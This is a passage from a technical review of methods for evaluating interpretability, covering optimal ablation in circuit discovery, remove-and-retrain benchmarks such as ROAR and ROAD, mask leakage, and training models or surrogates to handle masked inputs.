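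Li and Janson also looked for the layers in which GPT-2-XL recalls facts. They replaced the representation of the subject with a constant in prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". They then restored the original outputs of a few layers and measured how much of the lost probability of the right answer came back. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last word recovered 42.6%. With the earlier method, which adds random noise to the subject, the best group of five layers recovered 20.2%.

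Li and Janson fitted the constant for each group of layers to maximize recovery, which explains part of this increase. However, the same fitting should also have raised recovery for unimportant layers. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was only 1.7%, compared with 7.0% for noise, so the constant does seem to locate the recall more precisely.

### The benchmark comparison

In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) independently compared mean, optimal and counterfactual replacement values using edge attribution patching. This method uses gradients to estimate how much ablating each connection would change the output, then builds a circuit from the connections with the largest effects.

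To score a method, they built circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards. They measured how much of the intact model's preference for the right answer each circuit recovered, where 1 means a perfect match. The score is the average distance from 1 across sizes, so lower is better. Random circuits score around 0.7.

| Model and task | Mean | Optimal | Counterfactual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
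| GPT-2-small, indirect object | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5, indirect object | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that optimal and mean ablation perform similarly and that counterfactual ablation does better. On the multiple-choice task, the optimal constants halved the distance obtained with means, but on GPT-2-small they gave no improvement.

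This comparison favours counterfactual ablation because Mueller and colleagues also used it to score every circuit and, as they point out, one would expect circuits to do best under the kind of ablation that produced them. They also fitted the constants separately, then used them in a search method that considers each connection by itself. Li and Janson fit the constants together with the circuit because the best constant depends on what else is ablated. The benchmark therefore shows that adding optimal constants to an existing search method doesn't automatically improve it. It is much weaker evidence about whether the optimal gap is a good measure of a component's importance.

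InterpBench, one part of the benchmark, avoids the first problem because it is a model trained to contain a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues could therefore check directly whether a method ranked the true connections above the others. The mean scored 0.78, the optimal constant 0.77 and the counterfactual value 0.73, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The counterfactual advantage disappears here, but optimal constants still don't beat means.

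Running time also limits optimal ablation. Mueller and colleagues report that it becomes intractable as models grow, as does the memory use of uniform gradient sampling. They give results for optimal constants only on the smaller models, the largest with half a billion parameters. Means require no fitting, and the team also ran edge attribution patching with means on models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters.

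### Reproducing the model's mistakes

A circuit can have a small loss gap and still fail to explain part of what the model does. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this by measuring how often a circuit gives the same answer as the model, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. They fitted optimal constants jointly for each circuit, following Li and Janson.

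On the indirect-object task, GPT-2-small chose the wrong name of the two in 884 of 100,000 test prompts. The second task, Docstring, uses a four-layer model that picks the next argument in a Python function's documentation from 14 candidates. The model is wrong about 35% of the time. Besides the manual circuits, Zhang and colleagues tested circuits found by three automated methods, ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. Each cell below gives the percentage agreement on the model's correct answers, then on its errors.

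| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object, manual | 99.5 / 15.2 | 91.2 / 40.6 | 100.0 / 10.0 |
| Indirect object, ACDC | 97.3 / 11.8 | 91.5 / 24.8 | 99.7 / 8.1 |
| Indirect object, EAP-IG | 99.1 / 41.7 | 97.8 / 51.4 | 99.8 / 44.0 |
| Indirect object, Edge Pruning | 98.3 / 11.4 | 93.7 / 17.6 | 99.2 / 15.2 |
| Docstring, manual | 77.1 / 35.8 | 47.2 / 38.9 | 81.6 / 42.5 |
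| Docstring, ACDC (129 connections) | 67.7 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 56.3 | 83.4 / 41.5 |
| Docstring, ACDC (52 connections) | 74.8 / 37.2 | 59.0 / 42.0 | 78.9 / 39.1 |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | 65.6 / 69.4 | 66.3 / 66.3 | 89.9 / 60.0 |

Optimal constants gave the highest agreement on correct answers for all eight circuits. Agreement on errors was higher than with means for four circuits and lower for the other four. Optimal constants succeeded most clearly on the manual Docstring circuit, where they beat both alternatives on both measures. The clearest failure is the manual indirect-object circuit, which matches nearly every correct answer but only one error in ten.

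That last figure needs careful interpretation because there are only two names to choose from. A circuit that picked the right name 90% of the time, regardless of the model's answer, would agree with 90% of the model's correct answers and 10% of its errors. For any circuit whose accuracy doesn't depend on the model's answer, the two percentages add up to 100, so only the excess over 100 suggests that the circuit matches the model's mistakes more than chance would.

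Errors also tend to occur when the model is nearly undecided, and a noisy circuit may flip such answers by accident. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this by pairing errors with correct answers on which the model was equally undecided. On these pairs, the manual circuit's excess is 8.6 points with optimal constants, 9.7 with means and 11.3 with resampling, so by this measure the three replacement values are almost equally poor at reproducing errors. Resampling scores 40.6% in the table largely because it makes the circuit choose the wrong name more often overall.

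The main fault therefore lies in the circuit. Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads that the circuit had left out and restored them at 63 combinations of head and word position. They replaced the outputs of the remaining heads with means and kept all the feed-forward layers active. On a new test set, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Some of the restored heads carry information about the object in the sentence, which a constant can't supply because the object varies between prompts. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the object word with "snack" in the input to these heads, 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors turned back into correct answers.

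The loss gap doesn't show this because it is an average. Of the 13,000 prompts used to fit the constants, the model got only 135 wrong, so fitting the other 99% well is enough to make the gap small. The result also weakens Li and Janson's argument from manual circuits. If the manual circuit leaves out heads that change the model's answers, a measure that rates it nearly the best for its size isn't necessarily the more accurate one.

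In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), much the same group, found a related problem with resampled replacement values. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that automated methods had found for four language-model tasks. They scored each circuit by its loss gap under resampling, then checked how often it matched the model's answers on new prompts. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the smaller gap did worse on the new prompts.

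Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to the replacement values that a circuit receives from the ablated parts of the model. One circuit may happen to perform better with these values than another without being closer to what the intact model does. In 96 of 100 selected cases, restoring some of the original signals reversed the wrong ranking. The researchers tested resampled, mean and zero values, all chosen without regard to the circuit. Optimal constants could make the problem worse, because they are fitted to each circuit.

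### Can the constants awaken an unused mechanism?

Li and Janson themselves raise a more serious version of this concern. An optimal constant may be a value the component never takes, so it could switch on a mechanism the model doesn't use for the task.

Suppose a model's output is

(1 − g)r + gs

where r and s are two internal routes that both compute the right answer, and g is a switch that is 0 on every input. The model always uses r. Now consider a circuit that contains only s, so that the researcher ablates both r and g. Zero, mean and resample ablation all leave g at 0, and the output is whatever replaced r, which is useless. Optimal ablation can set g to 1. The output is then s, the loss gap is zero, and s appears to explain the model's behaviour completely although it never affected a single output.

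Li and Janson doubt that models have many dormant mechanisms. They also argue that replacing a component with a constant only removes computation, so any mechanism that appears must already exist in the model. This is true, but the same is true of s in the example.

Li and Janson reply with a test of random circuits, which should do well if fitted constants can make almost any set of connections perform the task. On the indirect-object task, random circuits of 400 to 500 connections had an average loss gap of 2.72 with optimal constants, compared with 0.18 for a circuit found by the search. With means instead of optimal constants, the gaps were 4.53 and 0.26. Li and Janson fitted the random circuits' constants for only 200 batches instead of the usual 10,000, but they report that in a smaller sample, random circuits improved little with more training.

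So constants can't turn an arbitrary set of connections into a working circuit. The test is weaker evidence against cases like the example above, because a random selection of connections would rarely include an entire unused route. A search that adjusts the connections and constants together is much more likely to find one, because its objective rewards any route that works, including routes through backup heads such as those in GPT-2-small.

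This is less likely when the replacement value is chosen without regard to the task. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code with most weights held at zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. To find the circuit for a task, they removed as many parts as they could while keeping the loss below a target, and froze each removed part at its mean over the whole pretraining data. That mean is the same for every task and every candidate circuit. In the example, using the mean would leave the switch at 0, so the circuit containing only s would fail.

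Gao and colleagues also ran the opposite test, ablating the few parts inside a circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. Performance fell sharply, which suggests that the model was using those parts. The same test would show that the unused route is unused, because ablating s while g is 0 changes nothing. But a circuit may still be genuine even if ablating it has little effect, because backups elsewhere in the model can compensate.

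## What does removing features and retraining the model measure?

In-filling and optimal ablation keep the model fixed and look for a replacement value that disrupts it little. Retraining instead uses a crude value, such as flat grey, and trains a new model on data altered in the same way. Because the new model's training data contains grey patches, any accuracy it loses should reflect missing information rather than unfamiliar inputs.

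In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) used this idea to build a test of attribution methods called ROAR, for Remove And Retrain. If a method ranks pixels correctly, a new model trained on images without the highest-ranked pixels should have little to learn from.

### The procedure and its cost

ROAR has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the original images, and use the attribution method to score every pixel of every training and test image.
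2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels with the average value for their colour channel.
3. Train a new classifier from random initial weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times and average the results.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced.

The faster accuracy falls, the better the attribution method scores. Hooker and colleagues also included two rankings that don't depend on the model, a random one and one from a Sobel filter, which gives high scores to edges. They used a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes).

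ROAR's main drawback is the amount of computation it requires. With 18 ways of scoring pixels, five removal levels, three datasets and five runs, it takes 1,350 trainings. Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, which keeps the highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest, bringing the total to 2,700 trainings on the 540 altered datasets they report (18 × 5 × 2 × 3). Testing a single new method on all three datasets requires training 75 networks and computing attributions for every training image, including ImageNet's 1.28 million.

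### What happened after retraining

Hooker and colleagues first replaced a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet image. The original classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained on such images reached 63.53%, only about 13 points below the original accuracy. The remaining pixels are spread across the whole image, and neighbouring pixels are similar, so much of the scene can be recovered.

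The results for attribution methods were less favorable. The table gives ImageNet accuracy after retraining with only 10% of the pixels left. Lower is better in the middle column, which shows the ROAR result, and higher is better in the last column, which shows the reverse test.

| Ranking | Top 90% removed | Bottom 90% removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 63.53% | 63.60% |
| Sobel filter | 65.94% | 65.79% |
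| Gradient | 66.75% | 67.63% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% | 70.38% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38% | 71.03% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 63.25% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 53.38% |

The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a pixel. Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop are two widely used refinements. Hooker and colleagues report that, by ROAR's measure, all three methods are worse than deleting pixels at random at every removal level, although in their own figures Guided Backprop is slightly ahead of random at 10% removal on all three datasets. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad do far better. They compute the gradient on 15 noisy copies of the image, then take the average square or the variance.

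The last column, however, shows that for Integrated Gradients, both the top tenth and the bottom tenth of the pixels are more useful to a new classifier than a random tenth. One likely reason is that a pixel that counts against the predicted class gets a negative score, so ROAR removes it last, even though a new classifier may learn a lot from it. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) names negative attributions as a cause of unexpectedly high accuracy under ROAR. It recommends reading the two tests together, since accuracy should be higher after removing the lowest-ranked features than after removing the highest-ranked ones. Hooker and colleagues found that squaring the scores, which discards the sign, made all three basic methods slightly better than random, so part of the methods' poor results comes from how ROAR orders the pixels.

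VarGrad, by contrast, has the best ROAR score in the table, but the tenth of pixels it ranks highest is less useful than a random tenth.

### Judging one model by training others

The retrained classifiers have the same architecture as the original, but they are different models from the one the attributions describe. Hase and colleagues raised this objection in general terms, and Shih and colleagues apply it to ROAR, which they consider more a test of whether a method finds the key features of a dataset than of whether it explains a particular model.

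Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and defend ROAR by considering the possible outcomes. If accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very probably informative to the original model. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the removed inputs were uninformative to that model or other inputs carry the same information.

The first part of this defence is fairly strong. If the original model had reached its accuracy without the removed inputs, a new model could in principle have learned to do the same. But if accuracy doesn't drop after retraining, we can't tell from that alone whether the original model used the inputs.

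An artificial dataset that Hooker and colleagues offer in support of ROAR also illustrates this weakness. It has 16 features, generated by

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

The label depends on whether the hidden number z is positive. Only the first four entries of the vector a are nonzero, so only the first four features depend on z. All 16 features contain a shared disturbance η, scaled by the entries of d, and each has a little noise ε of its own.

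Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that contain no information about z. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would under a good ranking. When they retrained the model, accuracy began to fall only after all 12 (75% of the features) were gone. They conclude that testing without retraining made a useless ranking look good.

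However, the fitted model may have used those 12 features. In a smaller example, the three features are 2s + n, s + n and n, where s is the signal and n is a shared disturbance. The third feature contains no signal, but half the difference between the first and the third is exactly s. Subtracting the second feature from the first also gives s, but if each feature has a little noise of its own, this amplifies that noise more, so a linear fit will favour the first formula. If we then set the third feature to zero, the model outputs s + n/2 and makes mistakes. A model retrained without the third feature recovers s by subtracting the second from the first. Retraining correctly shows that the data contain enough information without the third feature, but it does not show that the original model depended on it.

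The toy plan scorer shows the same gap between the data and the model. A scorer retrained without the key receives only the door's state, so it learns the average score for each state. As with in-filling, these averages are 10 for open and 0.36 for shut. The average squared error is 0.33, the lowest possible without the key.

An error of 0.33 means that the key is nearly redundant in the training plans once the door is known. The original scorer may still use the key. Retraining gives an error of 0.33 whether that scorer assigns −50 or 10 to the plan (0, 1), because no training plan has an open door without a key.

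### Redundant features

Redundancy can hide more than one feature at a time:

| Removed before retraining | Average squared error |
| --- | --- |
| Key | 0.33 |
| Door | 5.24 |
| Key and door | 23.31 |

The two separate errors add up to less than a quarter of the joint error, because a model retrained without the key can use the door instead, and vice versa. Hooker and colleagues measure accuracy at several removal levels partly to catch this problem. They expect accuracy to fall sharply when the last copy of some information is removed.

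This works if the attribution method ranks all the copies highly, but an accurate method may not. In the earlier example f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where the two features are always equal, a correct attribution for this model assigns all the importance to x₁. When ROAR removes x₁, the retrained model uses x₂ instead and accuracy stays the same, so the correct ranking appears uninformative.

Hooker and colleagues recommend either hiding, before retraining, any inputs that the model is known to ignore, or recomputing the attributions after each round. They consider neither step necessary for deep networks, which can use every input. But a deep network can almost ignore an input, as Frye and colleagues' census network did with the entry for sex.

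*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) identifies a related weakness. In its simplified analysis, accuracy falls only when ROAR has erased every pixel that separates the classes. Removing one pixel is enough if two images differ only in that pixel, but if a difference of the same size is split between two pixels, both must be removed. The score therefore depends on how the difference is spread across pixels. Because ROAR removes a pixel either completely or not at all, quite different attributions can also get the same score.

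### The shape of the hole

Retraining puts grey patches in the model's training distribution, but the patches can still carry information about the image. An attribution method uses the full image to choose which pixels to remove, so the pattern of removed pixels, called the mask, can reveal what the image showed, which is known as mask leakage.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method highlights the object, and ROAR replaces it with grey and trains a new classifier. The new classifier can still get every answer right by using the position of the grey patch. Because accuracy doesn't drop, ROAR gives the attribution method a poor score even though it correctly highlighted the object.

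Rong and colleagues describe the effect with mutual information, written I, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For the altered image x′, the class C and the mask M,

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left-hand side largely determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values once we know the mask, which is what ROAR is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask itself. The third is the information the mask would add to the altered image, and it offsets the second.

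With two equally common sides and an uninformative background, the first term is 0 bits and the second is 1 bit. If the removed pixels are grey, the mask is fully visible in the image, so the third term is 0 and the total is 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If nobody can tell where the filling is, the third term is 1 bit and the total drops to 0.

Leakage can also make a bad method score well in the reverse test, which removes the lowest-ranked pixels first. Rong and colleagues imagine a method that removes pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other. The method explains nothing about the classifier, but new models trained on its masked images would be perfectly accurate because the mask's position reveals the class.

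To see how much real masks reveal, Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on only the masks for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. With masks from a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a classifier that saw the full images and 10% for guessing. When all the replaced pixels had the same fixed value, a small network could also identify them with almost no errors. So a retrained classifier has access to the mask, and the mask alone contains nearly enough information to do the task.

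### ROAD

Rong and colleagues proposed noisy linear imputation, a filling method meant to make the mask harder to detect. It sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, their equations depend on each other, so the method solves them together. It then adds a little random noise to prevent a network from recognising filled-in pixels by their exact relation to their neighbours.

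Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by removing the highest-ranked pixels first, then by removing the lowest-ranked pixels first. This filling made the rankings from the two removal orders agree much better. They also compared each ranking with and without retraining. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Rankings compared | Fixed value | Noisy linear |
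| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest-first and lowest-first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest-first and lowest-first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, highest-first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, lowest-first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because it hardly changed the rankings once the filling was less conspicuous. They call the resulting test ROAD, for Remove and Debias. Evaluating one attribution method on CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 65 minutes with ROAR. ROAD also tests the original classifier, so the objection that retraining changes the model doesn't apply.

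Skipping retraining brings back the off-distribution problem, especially when little of the image is left. For one SmoothGrad variant, with the top 10% of pixels filled in, the original classifier had an accuracy of 67.7% and a retrained one 69.7%. With the top 90% filled in, their accuracies were 24.6% and 60.4%. So the two tests may rank methods similarly, but they give different drops in accuracy.

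The retrained classifier's 60.4% accuracy is also not far below its 65.2% with the fixed value. Since so many of the top-ranked pixels were removed, either the remaining pixels are still very informative or the filled-in regions still reveal the mask.

The improvement in agreement was also less clear on Food 101, a larger dataset with sharper images. The two removal orders agreed better than before when Rong and colleagues retrained the model, but slightly worse when they skipped retraining, as ROAD does.

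Rong and colleagues also tried a generative adversarial network, which hid the mask even better. They decided against it because it must be trained separately, and because it added features that weren't in the original image, such as new markings on a dog, and produced artifacts when most of the image was missing.

### Selectors that hide information in the mask

Leakage through the masks is unintended in ROAR, but some explanation methods reward it during training. These methods train two networks together: a selector that picks a few features of each input, and a predictor that must predict the answer from those features alone. The training objective rewards accurate predictions and penalises each selected feature.

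Suppose we train such a pair on the toy plans and mark each unselected concept as missing. The selector can drop the door from every plan where it is shut. The predictor then learns that a missing door means the door is shut, and it scores every plan correctly. The explanation lists the door as unimportant in the 55% of plans where it is shut, even though the shut door decides the score.

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, prove that this can happen with any "switch feature", meaning a feature that matters only through which of several ranges its value falls in. A selector and predictor that work as intended can be changed so that the selector drops the feature whenever its value falls in one chosen range, and the predictor treats the missing value as a sign of that range. The predictions are as good as before, but the selector uses fewer features, so the changed pair gets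 a strictly better training score. The pair can therefore mark the feature as unimportant at least as often as its most common range occurs.

The theorem shows that a leaking solution exists and scores better than the intended one. It doesn't show that training will find that solution, but experiments suggest that it often does. Ellinson and colleagues generated data in which the sign of one feature, the switch, decides which other features matter. Since each sign occurs half the time, leakage could hide the switch in half of all cases. INVASE and L2X, which train both networks together, identified the switch as important in about 51% and 58% of cases. REAL-x, which trains the predictor beforehand on inputs with randomly chosen features removed, always identified it.

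Ellinson and colleagues' own method, Hide&Seek, trains the networks together but fills gaps with random draws from each feature's distribution. It identified the switch in 100% of cases in the median run. They add that drawing from the conditional distribution given the selected features would in theory prevent leakage, because the filled-in data would have the same distribution as the originals. But in their proof they treat the set of removed features as fixed, whereas a selector chooses it based on the input. If a selector drops the temperature only on hot days, and half of all days are hot, a random filling leaves a hot reading on only a quarter of days, so the altered data no longer match the originals and the guarantee doesn't apply.

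### Why blurry maps score well

Hiding the mask doesn't correct for how clustered the removed pixels are. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two kinds of random mask on CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs. One removes scattered pixels and the other removes a single rectangle of the same total area. Neither uses information about the classifier.

| Share of image removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
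| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

A retrained network can infer removed pixels from their neighbours if they are scattered, but it can't infer the contents of a large hole, so ROAR would rate the rectangle as a far better explanation.

This casts doubt on the most encouraging result in Hooker and colleagues' study, the large lead of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared. They noticed that these two methods tend to remove whole objects, while the others spread their deletions more widely. Their random control removed scattered pixels, so part of the lead may come from the shape of the masks. On Birdsnap, the best VarGrad variant cut accuracy to 5.20% at 90% removal, close to the effect of a random rectangle on CUB-200, although the two results aren't directly comparable because the datasets and training procedures differ. An equally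 clustered random mask would have been a fairer control.

Song and colleagues tested for the problem by blurring attribution maps before using them. Transforming a map without using the model or the data can't add information about the model, by the data processing inequality. So if such a transformation improves the ROAR score, the improvement can't come from a better description of the model.

They first prove that an attribution map can get a better ROAR score after losing its information about the model. Their example is an image of two random black-or-white pixels, in which the first pixel is the label. The attribution map ranks the first pixel higher for half of the possible models and the second higher for the other half. After the top-ranked pixel is removed, a retrained classifier has an average accuracy of 75%. Replacing both scores with their sum, then subtracting a tiny amount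 from the second, makes every map identical, with the first pixel ranked higher. Accuracy falls to 50%, the best possible ROAR score, although the maps no longer contain any information about the model. This only works because the transformation happens to favour the pixel that holds the label. Subtracting from the first score instead would give the worst possible result.

Blurring helped much more often with real images. Song and colleagues applied two filters to nine kinds of map on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CUB-200, and removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. A Gaussian filter averages each pixel's score with those around it, and max-pooling replaces it with the highest score nearby. The table shows how often each filter lowered accuracy, which counts as a better result for the map.

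| Test | Gaussian filter | Max-pooling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

These counts don't measure the size of the effect, and Song and colleagues caution that individual differences can be small. The filters made the most difference on CUB-200 and gave no clear result for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse. The unfiltered maps follow the same pattern. Across methods, a mask's total variation, which is low when the mask is smooth, accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

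The ROAD results are especially informative because ROAD was designed to remove a bias caused by masks. Its noisy linear imputation makes a removed region harder to detect, but it can't restore what was in a large one. A shared bias toward smooth masks could also explain some of the agreement that Rong and colleagues observed between the two tests' rankings.

Whether the preference for smooth masks counts as a bias depends on what we want to know. It is appropriate for finding which pixels to delete together to destroy the most information, but misleading for finding which map best describes a particular classifier. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the masks' total variation next to ROAR and ROAD scores, and not ranking attribution methods by these scores alone. They don't advise against using either benchmark. Their evidence comes from images, where neighbouring pixels are strongly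 related, and they expect the bias may take a different form in text or graphs.

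## Can a model be trained once to accept missing parts?

ROAR needs new networks for every attribution method because each method removes different pixels. Another form of retraining takes less compute because it trains a single network with parts removed at random. The network is trained on so many different gaps that it should be able to process whichever one a researcher makes later. Random removal also prevents mask leakage during training, because a mask chosen independently of the input carries no information about it.

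The network must be able to distinguish a missing value from an ordinary one. Suppose we retrain the toy scorer of plans with each concept hidden half the time, and write a hidden concept as 0. A 0 can then mean that the concept is absent or that it is hidden. Under squared error, the best-fitting scorer gives the intact plan (1, 0) a score of 7.54 instead of 2, because (1, 1) with the door hidden now produces the same input. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by marking missing values with a value that no feature can take.

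Researchers use random masks to fine-tune the model they want to explain, to train a surrogate (a separate network that predicts the model's outputs from masked inputs), or to fit a small correction to the outputs of the frozen model.

### What the best surrogate predicts

Let f be the frozen model, M a random mask that is independent of the input X, and X_K the parts that the mask keeps. The surrogate g receives only X_K and M, and training minimises

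E[ (f(X) − g(X_K, M))² ]

Take all the cases with the same mask m and the same kept values x_K. The surrogate can't tell them apart, so it has to give them all the same answer, c. If μ is the average of f(X) over these cases, then

E[ (f(X) − c)² ] = E[ (f(X) − μ)² ] + (μ − c)²

The cross term is missing because deviations from an average themselves average to zero. The first term on the right doesn't depend on c, so the best answer is c = μ. Because the mask is independent of the input, knowing m adds nothing to what x_K reveals about the removed parts. They therefore follow the distribution p(R | K), and the best surrogate is

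g*(x_K, m) = E[ f(X) | X_K = x_K ]

Exact in-filling estimates this conditional average by sampling completions. In ROAR, the mask depends on the input, so the average covers only inputs that would have produced that mask, which causes leakage.

In the toy, hiding the key of a plan with a shut door leaves 45 plans (0, 0) and 10 plans (1, 0) out of every 55. The surrogate minimises 45c² + 10(c − 2)², which gives c = 20/55, or 0.36, the same as in-filling. The same surrogate covers the other masks:

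| What the surrogate receives | Matching training plans | Best output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Door open, key hidden | (1, 1) | 10 |
| Door shut, key hidden | (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 0.36 |
| Key, door hidden | (1, 1) and (1, 0) | 8.55 |
| No key, door hidden | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Nothing | all | 4.7 |

Like in-filling, a perfect surrogate therefore gives no information about how the scorer behaves off the data. It is trained only on the scorer's outputs for real plans, so it would be the same whether the scorer gave (0, 1) a score of −50 or 8.

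An imperfect generator can make the scorer run on (0, 1), which brings the −50 into the result, whereas an imperfect surrogate can fit its targets badly, but the −50 is never one of those targets. In Frye and colleagues' drug-survey experiment, a surrogate trained to predict the average output directly came much closer to the smallest achievable error than the generator did.

Training is harder when inputs have more features. Ellinson and colleagues point out that the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of features, so a network trained this way has to be flexible enough to predict well from all of them. Once trained, it needs one run per mask, whereas in-filling needs many completions.

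### A second network as judge

Jethani and colleagues trained such a network, EVAL-X, to detect selectors that encode the answer in their choice of features. EVAL-X can't learn this encoding because its training masks are random.

EVAL-X keeps each feature with probability one half and learns to predict the true label, not the output of another model. The best possible EVAL-X would give the true distribution of the label given the kept features, as Jethani and colleagues show for its log-likelihood objective. They tested four selectors on images of handwritten digits:

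| Selector | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2X, keeping one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-x | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-x | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X encodes the digit almost perfectly in the position of a single pixel. BASE-x, a control, optimises its selector as REAL-x does but trains the selector and predictor together, so the gap between BASE-x and REAL-x comes from joint training. On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays and gave REAL-x an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best.

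In the digit experiment, very sparse selections are off-distribution for EVAL-X itself. Its training masks keep about 392 of an image's 784 pixels, with a standard deviation of 14, so it was almost never trained on images reduced to a few dozen pixels. The middle two figures may therefore be too low, but the conclusion about L2X still holds because one pixel can't identify a digit. The test also favours REAL-x, which selects features to suit a predictor trained in exactly the same way as EVAL-X.

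Hase and colleagues object that EVAL-X is a different model from the one that does the task, so its scores may not reflect whether an explanation is faithful to the task model. This objection is stronger for EVAL-X than for a surrogate that imitates the task model's outputs, because EVAL-X learns from labels. The same EVAL-X model would therefore score explanations of two classifiers that make entirely different mistakes on the same data.

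### Fine-tuning the model itself

Hase and colleagues instead train the task model on texts with missing words, a method they call counterfactual training. They double every training batch by adding a copy of each text that keeps the original label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. The label may no longer be obvious from so few words, but they argue that the best model will then give calibrated probabilities based on the words that remain, which is again a conditional average.

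To test the effect, they trained BERT to judge how two sentences relate logically, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random. Counterfactual training raised accuracy on these damaged texts by up to 22.9 percentage points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between ways of removing a word, with only one significant difference remaining, of 2.23 points. Much of the apparent importance of the replacement value therefore came from the model's unfamiliarity with missing words.

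For ordinary models, in-filling by a language model was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best alternative in this experiment. But the comparison is uneven. In-filling takes more compute, so it used only one random mask per text, while the other methods took a majority vote over ten.

Counterfactual training cost little accuracy on intact texts:

| Dataset | Standard | Counterfactual training |
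| --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | 85.84% | 85.08% |
| BoolQ | 74.16% | 73.76% |
| FEVER | 89.66% | 89.72% |
| Evidence Inference | 58.81% | 57.35% |
| SST-2 | 92.89% | 92.43% |
| MultiRC | 68.96% | 67.76% |

The average loss is 0.7 points. Counterfactual training changed what a search for explanations could find. On SNLI, the sentence-pair task, the best search could find a few words that left the standard model 1.65 points more confident than the full text did. After counterfactual training, the best selections left the model 14.16 points less confident. Hase and colleagues think the standard model scores better only because unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a selection that pushes confidence to an extreme.

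Random masks still differ from the masks that explanations produce. Training on masks from real explanations would remove this difference, but it could require up to 1,000 times as many model runs. Hase and colleagues tried it only in the last round of training, and the resulting models sometimes scored similarly to standard ones.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) refined this method in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They left half of each batch intact and masked the other half, drawing a separate masking rate between 0% and 100% for each text. The model therefore saw every amount of masking, which EVAL-X did not. On average across 16 classification datasets, RoBERTa (a relative of BERT) lost no accuracy on intact text. Training took roughly twice as many passes through the data, and on two synthetic datasets up to three of five runs of the larger model failed to converge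 stably. Accuracy did fall when they masked every training text.

When every word is masked, a model receives only the text's length, so it should do at least as well as always predicting the most common class. Ordinary fine-tuned models did worse than this baseline, while models fine-tuned with masking matched it. Madsen and colleagues also used a statistical test to check whether the model's internal activations on texts masked by each attribution method looked like those on randomly masked validation texts. The test consistently found no significant difference only after masked fine-tuning. This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the inputs are in-distribution, because a statistical test can miss a difference.

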